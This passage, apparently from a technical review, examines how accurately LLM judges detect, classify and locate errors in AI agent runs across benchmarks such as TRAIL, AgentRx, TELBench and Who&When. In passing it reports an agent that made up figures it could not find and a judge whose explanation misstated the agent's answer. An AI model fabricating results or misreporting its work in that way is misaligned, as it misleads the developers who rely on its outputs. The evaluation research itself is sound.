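| Overlapping categories | Both labels satisfy their definitions | The overlap rule; add a near-miss example |
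| Vague definition | People also disagree with each other | The definition or its threshold |
| Missing category | Several runs get similar "other" labels | Add a category or widen one |
| Missed or misread evidence | The definition is clear, but the judge counts the shirts wrongly | The judge's input, tools or model |
| Wrong human label | The log contradicts the annotation | The label, after an independent review |

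A developer can check whether the judge is having trouble finding the error by giving it the step the annotator marked and asking only for the category. If the judge now chooses the right category, the codebook is probably clear enough and the trouble is in finding the error. If it still labels step 7 "invention", the boundary between the categories needs work, or the judge has misread the output.

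Resolving disagreements for MAST took about ten hours over three rounds of five runs each, or 40 minutes per run, not counting the labelling itself. Teams can save effort by concentrating on the pairs of categories that cause the most confusion and leaving alone those that already work.

The retest needs fresh runs because the rewritten definition may fit only the cases that prompted it. A rule such as "a wrong count of products is a misinterpretation" fixes the T-shirt run but doesn't help with a misread delivery date. The retest also needs enough cases to distinguish an improvement from chance. Suppose annotators marked 20 errors as misinterpretations and the judge called 9 of them inventions. After the rewrite, it makes the same mistake on 3 of 20 fresh misinterpretations. If the rewrite had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. Testing the old and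 new wording on the same fresh runs is more sensitive.

A judge's labels can also change when a definition is only slightly reworded. Pitre and colleagues had a model label 304 debates for premature consensus twice, using nearly identical definitions. The two sets of labels agreed on 81.2% of the debates (kappa 0.62), so about 57 debates changed label. The rewording and random variation in the model's answers could each have contributed. A developer should therefore run the old wording twice before testing a new one, and attribute to the new wording only the changes beyond those seen between the two runs. Another easy test is to shuffle the order of the categories in the prompt. If many more labels change than in the repeated run, the judge's choice depends partly on a category's position in the list.

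Once the retest is satisfactory, the team should freeze the codebook, give it a version number and relabel the earlier runs with it. Otherwise, a category may seem more common from one month to the next only because its definition became broader.

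## How accurate are judges on runs that people have labelled?

A plain judge is one model that reads the whole run in a single prompt, without extra checks or tools. On phone tasks, the best plain judges agree with people in roughly nine runs out of ten about whether the agent succeeded. They do much worse when they also have to name the kind of error or find where it occurred.

### Did the agent succeed?

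In 2025, Lù and colleagues released AgentRewardBench, an early large test of judges on 1,302 web-agent runs with human verdicts. Their judge prompt has four questions: whether the agent completed the task, whether it caused side effects, whether its actions were efficient and whether it got stuck in a loop.

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted that prompt and several others to phones. They collected 931 runs by four agents on 289 tasks in 68 Android apps. Two to four graduate students independently decided whether each run had succeeded, then discussed their disagreements. The final labels are 492 successes and 439 failures, so a judge that always answered "success" would be 53% accurate.

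The team tried six judge designs with five models each, and the 30 combinations scored between 76.4% and 90.9%. The best combination was the simplest design with Gemini 3 Flash. This judge receives the instruction, the agent's actions in order and 48 evenly spaced screenshots from the run, shrunk to at most 600 pixels on the longer side. The same design scored 90.8% with GPT-5-mini and 85% to 86% with the other three models. The adapted AgentRewardBench prompt scored between 82.8% and 89.3%. The sampling error on 931 runs is about two points either way, and somewhat more because several runs share a task, so the two best results are effectively tied.

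More elaborate designs didn't reliably help, but the choice of evidence affected the scores. A judge given only the last screenshot and a list of its elements scored 76% to 84%. GPT-5-mini scored 87.1% with three full-size screenshots, 91.2% with sixteen at a quarter of the resolution, and 86.6% with 192 tiny ones. For most of these tasks, a few legible images from across the run seem to be enough.

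The best judge, at 91% accuracy, may be almost as accurate as a single annotator. Two annotators gave the same verdict 88.4% of the time. If all annotators were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have to be right on about 94% of runs. Annotators probably share some mistakes, which would make their true accuracy lower and the gap between them and the judge smaller.

Judges do less well when the task is a chain of dependent tool calls, such as looking up an order and then using its number to request a refund. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) contains 3,808 cases of this kind at three levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, six judges, ranging from small open models to frontier models, all scored between 77% and 82% without access to the correct answer. *AgentJudgeBench* interprets this as a limit that larger models can't exceed.

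That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The ceiling depends partly on the prompt, as the researchers found for the weaker agents. The reference verdicts also come from a program, which may reject a valid way of doing the task that a good judge would accept. In a separate comparison with people, GPT-OSS-120B agreed best with the human verdicts, whereas QwQ-32B matched the program most closely when judges had the correct answer.

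Giving the judges the correct answer lowered GPT-5.4's agreement with the program by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. The researchers suspect that these judges relied on the answer too heavily, perhaps by marking down any workflow that differed from the one supplied. This is a reason for caution about pipelines like CocoaBench's, which always give the judge the expected answer.

### What kind of error was it?

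The MAST judge's kappa of up to 0.77 is among the better results for failure categories. The judge only had to decide whether each category occurred somewhere in a run. TRAIL's task is harder because the judge has to list every error with its span and choose from more than twenty categories.

About four-fifths of the runs in TRAIL come from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, and in these a manager agent directs a search agent. The rest come from SWE-bench, where a single agent has to fix a bug in a real software project. Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra rules, such as limits on how much it could print, to provoke more errors. This probably makes failures to follow instructions more common than in ordinary use. The paper reports 148 runs and 841 errors in total, but the figures for GAIA and SWE-bench in its appendix add up to 149 runs and 835 errors.

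Deshpande and colleagues tested eight models in May 2025. A year later, Madvil and colleagues repeated the test with three newer models. The scores below are weighted F1 for categories, where 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Tested | GAIA runs | SWE-bench runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.389 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 0.337 | 0.213 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.296 | too long |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 0.254 | too long |
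| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 0.218 | 0.166 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.434 | 0.504 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 0.352 | 0.410 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 0.238 | 0.330 |

The best score on coding runs more than doubled, from 0.213 to 0.504. Some of this improvement may come from an easier test, because Madvil and colleagues excluded runs that did not fit into a model's input, and the longest runs are probably among the hardest. For GPT-5.4, they excluded 23% of the coding runs and 6% of the GAIA runs. On the GAIA runs, where exclusions matter less, the best score rose only from 0.389 to 0.434.

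The averages conceal very uneven results for individual categories. Among the 2025 models, nearly all scored 0.00 on context handling failures, in which an agent loses track of information or instructions from earlier in the run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed 0.18. On goal deviation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.41, while o1 and the models without extended reasoning scored 0.05 or less. The best judge also changed with the category:

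- On choosing the wrong tool, o3 reached 0.53, while most models scored 0.08 or less.
- On task orchestration, meaning how agents divide and coordinate a job, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.47 and every other model scored 0.08 or less.
- On formatting errors, GPT-4.1 scored 0.43, well above o3, a stronger model on most of the benchmark.

Many TRAIL categories have only a few examples, so choosing a judge for each category on this basis would be a mistake. Context handling is a more convincing weakness, because almost every model failed at it.

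Some of the categories also overlap. TRAIL defines goal deviation as departing from the task or subtask, and instruction non-compliance as doing something other than the task provided. Madvil and colleagues found a span in which an agent answered from memory instead of running the search it was supposed to make, and the annotators had recorded both categories for this one act. A judge that sensibly reported a single error there would have missed one of the two labels.

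In AgentRx, the judge gives one category per run. With nine categories to choose from, the plain GPT-5 judge tested by Barke and colleagues may look much better than chance, but a fairer comparison is with a judge that always gives the most common category:

| Collection | Plain judge | Most common category | Always naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 25.3% | Under-specified user intent | 27.6% |
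| Flash | 53.9% | Misinterpretation of tool output | 33.3% |
| Magentic-One | 36.4% | Misinterpretation of tool output | 34.1% |

On two of the three collections, the judge's category was therefore about as accurate as always choosing the most common category. That comparison slightly favours the fixed answer, because finding the most common category requires the labels. A judge that varies its answer can also identify some of the rarer failures, which a fixed answer always misses. Still, a developer who acted on the judge's categories for the retail agent would be misled about three times in four.

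Some of the judge's wrong answers may describe a different error in the same run. On Magentic-One, the judge's category matched at least one recorded failure in 58.3% of runs, which is 22 points higher than the share where it matched the failure that counted. On the retail runs, the difference was only ten points. Magentic-One runs contain 6.7 recorded failures on average and retail runs 1.3, so the judge has many more chances on Magentic-One to name a real failure other than the one that counted.

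### Where did it happen?

TRAIL's joint score, which requires both the right category and the right span, is the most widely quoted result for plain judges. In May 2025 the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the GAIA runs and 5.0% on the SWE-bench runs. The paper's headline figure of 11% is roughly the unweighted average of the two, although there are almost four times as many GAIA runs as SWE-bench runs.

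Six employees of Patronus AI wrote TRAIL, and three of them had previously built a judge model called Glider. They therefore have an interest in showing that ordinary models are poor judges. So does Deepchecks, whose employees retested the benchmark in a paper that presents the company's own evaluation framework. The low scores may be accurate, but a test by people with no product to promote would be more persuasive.

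The 2026 models did not beat the older joint scores:

| Judge | GAIA location | GAIA joint | SWE-bench location | SWE-bench joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.546 | 0.183 | 0.238 | 0.050 |
| o3 (2025) | 0.535 | 0.092 | too long | too long |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.292 | 0.146 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 0.336 | 0.106 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 0.259 | 0.087 | 0.072 | 0.003 |

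Newer models are better at recognising errors, so their lower location accuracy probably has some explanation other than a decline in their ability to find them. Location accuracy is the share of reported spans that contain a labelled error. According to TRAIL's appendix, 383 of the 977 GAIA spans and 192 of the 1,010 SWE-bench spans contain one. If those totals include every span a judge could name, random picks would score 39% on the GAIA runs and 19% on the SWE-bench runs. All three 2026 models scored below those levels.

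A judge that recognises many kinds of error should not be worse than random at choosing spans, so something besides poor understanding may be lowering the location scores. One possible cause is that TRAIL identifies spans by 16-character codes instead of step numbers, and a judge that copies a code wrongly gets no credit. Another is that the log records a call to the model and the resulting tool call as separate spans, so a judge may notice the error but name the neighbouring span. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored exactly zero for location on the coding runs but 0.41 for categories, which is hard to explain by poor understanding alone. When software gave GPT-5.4 the spans separately, so that it didn't have to pick one from the whole log, its location accuracy on the coding runs rose from 0.07 to 0.86.

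The labels are inconsistent about which of two neighbouring spans contains an error. In one GAIA run, the agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators marked the tool's span as the error at steps 4 and 5 but the model's span at steps 6 and 7, even though the mistake was the same. A judge that treated all four steps alike could match every label only by reporting both spans at each step. Madvil and colleagues don't estimate how common such cases are, so it is unclear how much of the low score they explain.

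For these reasons, TRAIL's joint scores are poor evidence of how well a judge understands a run. The same eight models also rated each run from 1 to 5 on qualities such as reliability and planning. On the coding runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ratings, despite its joint score of 5%. It could apparently tell better runs from worse ones, even though it almost never matched a labelled error exactly. o3's location accuracy rose from 0.331 at low reasoning effort to 0.535 at high effort, but its joint score was highest at medium effort.

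#### Numbered spans in research runs

TELBench avoids the problem with identifiers because its spans are numbered and the judge returns only the numbers. Each run has about 12 spans on average. Wang, Feng and colleagues divided the 1,000 runs into 600 easy and 400 hard ones. The hard runs are longer, with subtler errors and more harmless exploration around them. The table gives the results for plain judges in percent. "First error" is the share of runs in which the earliest span the judge flagged was also the earliest labelled one. The paper calls the Claude model Sonnet 4.5 in its text but Sonnet 4.6 in its results table.

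| Judge | F1, easy | F1, hard | First error, easy | First error, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 | 30.7 | 21.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.4 | 27.4 | 20.5 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 24.0 | 18.7 | 15.7 | 4.8 |

These scores are low even though TELBench is limited to fairly unambiguous errors. Copying errors can't explain the low scores here. The judges' main weakness is that they miss errors. On the hard runs, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 53% and a recall of 23%, so it flagged, very roughly, fewer than half as many spans as the annotators did.

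Missed errors especially hurt the first-error score. If an agent settles on the wrong person in span 3 and repeats the name in spans 7 and 10, a judge that flags only the last two detects the problem but gets its origin wrong. In a run of 12 spans, a random guess would find the first error 8% of the time. On the hard runs, three of the four judges scored below that and the other scored barely above it. Hard runs are longer than average, so chance is somewhat lower there, but the judges' scores were still close to it. These judges would be of little use on their own to a developer who wants to know where a long research run first went wrong.

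Wang, Feng and colleagues also compared Qwen models of different sizes, and the larger ones did not consistently score better on either measure.

#### Three kinds of failed run

In AgentRx, where the judge names a single step, the exact-step accuracy of the plain GPT-5 judge varied from 32% to 81%:

| | Retail | Flash | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 29 | 42 | 44 |
| Median steps per run | 36 | 3 | 33 |
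| Average tokens per run | 4,889 | 6,415 | 16,484 |
| Recorded failures per run | 1.3 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Exact step | 32.2% | 80.9% | 31.8% |
| Within three steps | 50.6% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Within five steps | 66.7% | 100% | 53.3% |
| Average distance in steps | 5.7 | 0.2 | 22.1 |

Flash runs are easier because they have few steps to choose from, even though they contain more text than the retail runs. Each Flash step follows the team's troubleshooting guide and averages eight smaller actions, so naming the step is less precise than naming one message in a retail conversation. A random guess is right a third of the time in a three-step run, compared with about 3% of the time in a 36-step run. The retail result of 32.2% is therefore much further above chance, in relative terms, than it first appears.

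The number of failures seems to matter less for exact-step accuracy. Retail and Magentic-One runs have similar numbers of steps and nearly the same exact-step accuracy, although Magentic-One runs contain five times as many failures. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two collections, which also differ in their agents and tasks. The extra failures may explain why wrong answers on Magentic-One are so far from the correct step, since a judge that chooses the wrong failure can pick a step almost anywhere in the run.

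Some Magentic-One runs are also very long, with up to 130 steps. On 27 runs of at most 50 steps, the judge picked the exact step 42% of the time and was off by five steps on average. Its overall accuracy was 31.8%, so it must have been right on about 16% of the other 17 runs.

A judge with 32% accuracy can still help a developer. On the retail runs, a developer who read the step the judge picked and the five steps on either side would have found the labelled failure in two thirds of runs. They would have read up to 11 steps instead of 36, but missed the labelled failure in the remaining third.

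### What can planted errors add?

Some researchers avoid unreliable labels by planting known errors in runs, as in Who&When Pro. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built 472 pairs this way in *Time to REFLECT*, using the runs and final reports of research agents. Each pair consists of an original run or report and a copy in which a language model changed only one step or passage, to introduce a specified error. Two annotators then checked that the error was present in the copy and absent from the original, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.86.

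The judge scores the two versions separately on several criteria, and the scores are averaged. It is correct only if the original gets a strictly higher score. For example, suppose a retail agent correctly reports 12 T-shirts and the editor changes this to 11. A judge that gives both versions 4 out of 5 has failed the test. The results for some of the 14 judges were:

| Judge | Reasoning (140 pairs) | Tool use (132 pairs) | Final report (200 pairs) |
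|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

These figures are not comparable with accuracy on an ordinary choice between two options, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-32B, which scored zero on reasoning, almost certainly gave most of those pairs equal scores, since a judge with random preferences would have got some right. The test measures whether one local error changes the overall score a judge gives. A judge might fail it and still find the error when told to look for one, so the results are most relevant to people who use judges to grade runs or choose the best of several.

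The rankings also change with the kind of error. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, did best on reasoning errors but was half as accurate as GPT-5.3-Codex on tool-use errors. Within tool use, GPT-5.4 detected 90.9% of structure errors and 37.0% of groundedness errors. The percentages imply that there are only 11 structure pairs, so 90.9% is 10 out of 11. The 37.0% is based on 54 pairs and is more reliable.

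Planting an error in a run provides a label that is certain and a control, the original version. The original may contain other errors, because the team only checked that the planted kind was absent from the chosen place, but both versions share them. If the judge's scores for the two versions differ by more than its usual variation, the planted error is the cause.

The disadvantage is that a planted error doesn't affect the later steps in a REFLECT run, which come from an agent that never made the mistake. In a real run, an agent that miscounts the T-shirts may repeat the number, and the customer may object, which gives the judge more chances to notice the error. But these consequences can also hide where the error began, since a judge may blame the step where the trouble became obvious. A planted error might be easier to find if the unchanged steps after it contradict it. It is therefore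 hard to predict whether judges will be more or less accurate on planted errors than on natural ones.

Planted errors also don't show how often agents make each mistake, and researchers can plant only the kinds they have thought of. The paired scores don't measure false alarms either, because a judge can give the original run a higher score while objecting to half of its correct steps. Deshpande and colleagues suggest planting errors in existing runs to fill TRAIL's rarest categories. This would provide enough cases to estimate a judge's recall on errors such as a tool running out of memory. Researchers would still have to measure its precision on ordinary runs, where such failures are rare and most steps are correct.

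## Why does accuracy fall on long runs, and does reading in pieces help?

On the Magentic-One runs in AgentRx, the plain GPT-5 judge named the right step in 42% of runs of up to 50 steps, but in only about 16% of longer ones. Four causes could produce such a fall:

- The log is longer than the model's input limit.
- The log fits, but the judge overlooks evidence in it.
- A longer run has more steps to choose from, so a guess is less likely to be right.
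- A longer run usually contains more errors, so the judge may report the wrong one.

Raising a judge's input limit helps only when the log is too long for the current limit. Lucky guesses would be rarer on long logs even if the judge read them as well as short ones.

A run can also be long in either steps or tokens, the words and parts of words that models read. TRAIL's web-research runs average only 8 spans but 287,000 tokens, presumably because each logged call to the model repeats the conversation so far. The retail runs in AgentRx have a median of 36 steps but average under 5,000 tokens. A TRAIL log may not fit in the model's input, while a retail log fits easily but contains many steps that the judge could wrongly pick.

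### Logs that do not fit

In 2025, Deshpande and colleagues measured the length of the raw logs they gave to judges. The coding logs averaged 617,000 tokens, and the longest had 2.05 million. The longest web-research log had 7.5 million. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 200,000 tokens and GPT-4.1 accepted a million, so some logs were too long for either.

Input limits have since grown, but some logs still exceed them. When Madvil and colleagues gave whole logs to three 2026 models, they had to exclude 6% to 9% of the web-research runs and 23% to 29% of the coding runs. They expect the problem to persist because agents' logs are growing too. But removing repeated text from the raw logs would probably make many of them fit.

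The input limit can't explain the poor results on most other datasets. The Magentic-One runs in AgentRx average about 16,000 tokens, far below the limit of any current frontier model.

### Evidence overlooked within the limit

In TRAIL, scores fall as logs get longer. Deshpande and colleagues report the Pearson and Spearman correlations between log length and each score. Pearson's measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their rank order. For both, 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse relation.

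| Score | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Location accuracy | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| Joint accuracy | −0.29 | −0.35 |
| Category F1 | −0.30 | −0.23 |

These correlations are weak, with a linear fit accounting for only 8% to 14% of the variation in scores (the squares of the Pearson figures). The coding logs are also about twice as long on average as the web-research logs, and they come from a different agent doing a different kind of task. The correlations therefore don't establish that length itself is the cause.

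On TELBench, plain judges missed a larger share of the errors in hard runs, which are longer than the easy ones, but their flags were more often correct. In tests by Wang, Feng and colleagues, GPT-5.4's recall fell from 34% on easy runs to 23% on hard ones, while its precision rose from 43% to 53%. The other three plain judges changed in the same directions. This is consistent with the judges overlooking evidence in longer runs, although the hard runs also contain subtler errors by design.

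Tests with ordinary documents can vary the length more directly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports results for 26 models with inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median accuracy loss was 10.4 percentage points, and only one model lost nothing. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things not in the documents. A judge with the same weakness might report errors that the agent never made.

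*ATLAS* (May 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most models' scores fell steadily up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points by a million tokens, while GLM-4.7 dropped from 30.1 to 5.8. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Larger input limits have therefore not removed the problem, though the better models now decline gradually. Newer models may do better still.

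Accuracy depends on the difficulty of the question as well as the length of the run. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models on synthetic tasks that were all 128,000 tokens long. Several frontier models did well on the easier versions, but every model's score fell sharply as the tasks became harder. Finding a decisive error is more like the harder tasks because the judge has to compare many steps with each other, so a model that can retrieve one fact from a long document may still be a poor judge of a long run.

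### More steps to choose from

Who&When contains 126 short runs of 5 to 10 steps, produced by automatically generated teams of agents, and 58 long runs of 5 to 130 steps, produced by Magentic-One. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the runs one step at a time. It named the right step in 20.4% of the short runs and 7.9% of the long ones, averaged over tests where it was and wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

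They also give the accuracy of random guessing, which is 19.06% on the short runs and 4.16% on the long ones. By these baselines, GPT-4o was close to chance on the short runs and almost twice as accurate as chance on the long ones, so the drop in chance accuracy would explain the entire fall in GPT-4o's accuracy.

However, the 19% baseline for the short runs looks too high. A random guess in a run of n steps is right 1/n of the time, so the average could be 19% only if nearly every run had five steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 9 steps, which implies a baseline of about 12%.

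A simple model gives a better idea of how much chance contributes. Suppose a judge knows the right step in a share k of runs and guesses at random in the others, where a guess is right with probability c. Then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × c

If the judge knew the answer equally often in short and long runs, its accuracy would fall only because c is smaller in the long ones:

fall due to chance = (1 − k) × (c_short − c_long)

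With c at 12% on the short runs and 4.2% on the long ones, GPT-4o's k on the short runs is about 10%. Chance accounts for 7 of the 12.5 percentage points of accuracy it lost.

The same calculation works for newer judges. Zheng and colleagues prompted five 2026 models directly with runs from Who&When. Their scores are consistent with a split of 63 short and 28 long runs. On the long runs, exact-step accuracy ranged from 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Claude Opus 4.8, a difference of only four runs. *DeFA* (2026) presents a procedure that follows the dependencies between steps and reports the procedure's accuracy by run length.

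| Judge | Shorter runs | Longer runs | Fall in points | Part due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | 20.4% | 7.9% | 12.5 | about 7 |
| Average of five 2026 models | 48.6% | 32.9% | 15.7 | about 5 |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 (11–32 and 33–130 steps) | 45.8% | 17.2% | 28.6 | at most 5 |

Chance explains more than half of the fall for a judge that mostly guesses, but a third or less for better judges. The rest must come from overlooked evidence, competing errors or differences between the runs. In Who&When, the short and long runs come from different agents, so length is not the only difference between them. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) reports that all six methods tested scored lower on its 1,140 long runs than on Who&When, but cautions that the two datasets also differ in their domains and workflows. A cleaner test would insert harmless steps into a run and check whether the judge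 still finds the same error.

Zhang and colleagues also divided the Magentic-One runs into five bands by length (5–17, 19–29, 31–49, 51–91 and 93–130 steps). Accuracy declined with length, and exact-step accuracy approached zero in the longest band. A random guess on runs that long would be right only about 1% of the time. If the 58 runs were spread evenly, each band would have about 12. A judge with a true accuracy of 5% would get none of 12 runs right more than half the time. The result confirms that GPT-4o was of little use on very long runs, but the bands are too small to show exactly where it stopped being useful.

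Run length affects accuracy less for naming the agent at fault than for finding the exact step, because a team has only a few agents however long the run is. When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53% of the short runs and 54% of the long ones. Within the Magentic-One runs, accuracy at naming the agent did fall with length, but less than exact-step accuracy did.

### More errors in longer runs

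TRAIL's coding runs contain about 8 labelled errors each, and its web-research runs about 5. The coding runs also have four times as many spans, so their errors are spread more thinly. A judge that has to list every error therefore has more errors to find among more correct steps. If the judge has to name only one step, each additional error is another plausible wrong answer.

Some of these competing errors are copied from earlier steps. If a coordinating agent gives a faulty instruction and a specialist follows it, both steps look wrong, but only the instruction needs fixing. LongRCA Bench introduces a method for such cases. It retrieves the original records that may contain the error, then compares them with earlier instructions to check whether the error was already there.

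It is unclear how much the extra errors matter, because the judge in AgentRx found the exact step almost as often on the error-filled Magentic-One runs as on the retail runs.

### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures. In the all-at-once procedure, the judge receives the task and the complete log in one prompt and returns the agent and step at fault, with a reason.

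The step-by-step procedure works as follows:

1. Give the judge the task and the first step.
2. Ask whether the latest step contains an error that could hinder the solution.
3. If the judge answers yes, stop and return that step.
4. If it answers no, add the next step to the prompt and ask again. If the log ends without a yes, return no answer.

Binary search repeatedly halves the log:

1. Give the judge a stretch of the log, starting with all of it.
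2. Ask which half contains the most critical mistake.
3. Discard the other half and repeat until one step remains.

They also tried a hybrid, in which the judge first reads the whole run to name the agent at fault and then checks only that agent's actions step by step. The table gives the 2025 results with GPT-4o in percent, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer. It includes hybrid results only for the long runs.

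| Procedure | Agent, short runs | Agent, long runs | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Binary search | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |
| Hybrid | – | 57.0 | – | 12.3 |

Reading the whole run at once was best for naming the agent and worst for naming the step. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the context, which helps a judge compare agents but makes a particular step harder to find. The hybrid's improvement to 12.28% is small in absolute terms, about seven correct runs instead of four or five. Its step accuracy is also limited because it named the wrong agent in 43% of runs, and in those it could not then find the right step.

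Some of the differences may come from the prompts, because their target errors differ. In the step-by-step prompt, the target is any error that could hinder the solution. In the binary-search prompt, it is the most critical error, and in the all-at-once prompt, it is the first mistake by the agent most responsible.

Giving the judge the correct answer to the task helped most on the short runs, where it raised step-by-step reading from 15.3% to 25.5%. On the long runs, the same procedure scored 7.0% with the answer and 8.8% without it. Zhang and colleagues write that the answer improved every procedure on every measure, but their results include exceptions such as this one.

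#### Stopping at the first suspicion

A judge that reads step by step has to assess each action before reading what happened next. In the T-shirt run, it would probably stop at the missing authentication in step 3 and never reach the miscount at step 7.

False alarms also build up. Suppose the judge wrongly objects to a share f of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it gets as far as an error at step t is:

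(1 − f)^(t − 1)

Even if the false-alarm rate f is only 3% per step, the judge reaches an error at step 5 without a false alarm in 89% of runs, at step 20 in 56% and at step 60 in 17%. Zhang and colleagues ask the judge not to be "overly critical", which should reduce false alarms but may also make it miss real errors.

#### Halving the log

Binary search needs only about log₂(n) decisions for a run of n steps, but a single wrong one discards the right step for good. If each decision is right with probability h, the judge finds the step with probability:

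h^(log₂ n)

A 30-step run needs about five decisions. A judge that gets each decision right 80% of the time would find the step in only 33% of such runs. GPT-4o's 6.9% accuracy corresponds to roughly 59% per decision, which is little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Halving also separates evidence that the judge needs to see together. If an agent settles on the wrong name at step 10 and a page at step 40 contradicts it, the judge may discard the half containing the page, and then the name will look fine. In the published prompt, the judge sees the whole stretch before choosing a half. The published pseudocode makes the problem worse, because the judge has to decide whether the error is in the first half after seeing only that half.

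#### Rough answers and stronger models

When an answer within five steps of the label counts as correct, reading the whole run at once was the most accurate method on the long runs, at 43%, compared with 34% for step-by-step reading and 36% for binary search. A random guess in a 30-step run would be that close about a third of the time, so the two methods that read in pieces did no better than guessing by this measure.

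Better models have improved accuracy more than any choice between these procedures. The five 2026 models averaged 33% on long runs with direct prompting, more than four times GPT-4o's best score without the hybrid. The comparison isn't exact, because Zheng and colleagues used only about half of the long runs.

### Reading a nested log from both ends

Agent software often records a log as a tree, in which an agent's span contains the spans for the calls it made. Madvil and colleagues use this structure to split the reading into two parts.

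In the bottom-up part, the judge examines each call to a model or tool separately, with context from neighbouring spans where needed. It scores the call from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the output follows the instructions and whether a tool call achieved its purpose. A score below a threshold marks the span as failed, and by default the failure also counts against every span above it in the tree. In the top-down part, the judge considers everything an agent did, including the work of its subagents. It checks whether the agent kept to its plan, gathered the information it needed, avoided wasteful repeat tool calls and answered the whole question.

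The table compares GPT-5.4 reading each TRAIL log in one pass with GPT-5.4 inside this system:

| | Web research, one pass | Web research, both ends | Coding, one pass | Coding, both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location accuracy | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Category F1 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Joint accuracy | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Runs excluded as too long | 6% | 0% | 23% | 0% |

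When the judge receives each span separately, location accuracy no longer falls on the longer coding runs. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the method limits accuracy, rather than the model. That is plausible, but the size of the gain is misleading because the judge also no longer has to copy span identifiers, which probably lowered the one-pass scores. The smaller gains in category F1, which counts missed errors and doesn't depend on identifiers, are probably a better measure of the benefit of reading in pieces.

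Even those gains could have several causes, because the system also asks different questions and makes many more model calls. Deepchecks produced the figures itself.

One of their examples shows why they read from both ends. An agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video, failed and made them up. The annotators recorded four errors. Both readings caught the invented figures. Only bottom-up reading caught a badly formatted tool call, and only top-down reading caught the poor search and the wasteful repetition, which are visible only across several spans.

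In the full example, the judge gave the final answer 2 out of 5, but its written explanation includes the claim that the answer "correctly represents" the figures. The agent had never found those figures, which the final span alone does not show. A developer who read only that explanation would be misled.

Failing every parent of a failed span is also crude because, as Madvil and colleagues acknowledge, a trivial formatting error in a long run marks the whole run as a failure. Longer runs are more likely to contain such an error.

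### Larger units

TELBench reduces the number of choices by grouping steps into semantic spans. Wang, Feng and colleagues first attach each tool call to its result and put subagents' actions in chronological order. A new span begins when the agent changes its aim, for example to search for something else, consider other candidates or check a different condition. Retries and reworded queries stay in the same span.

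Using larger units, called spans, makes a random guess more likely to be right and keeps a claim close to its evidence. It also makes the answer less precise, since a developer still has to find the error within the span. Even with these larger units, both the plain judge and a more elaborate one that the team built became less accurate as the number of spans grew.

### Shortened and summarised logs

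A shorter log is easier to read, but the program that shortens it has to select what to keep before anyone knows what the error was. CocoaBench, for example, puts fixed limits on the length of each observation, while newer methods select what to keep more carefully.

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that models normal execution with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. The filter treats steps that the autoencoder rebuilds badly as suspicious and passes only those steps and their surroundings to the judge. On Who&When, it raised the accuracy of six existing judging methods by an average of 7.7 points for identifying the exact step and 11.2 points for identifying the agent. The judging methods stayed the same, so the gain is good evidence that surplus text and candidates hurt accuracy. But an error can look normal,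 and the filter might remove it. For example, a reply with the wrong number of T-shirts looks much like one with the right number.

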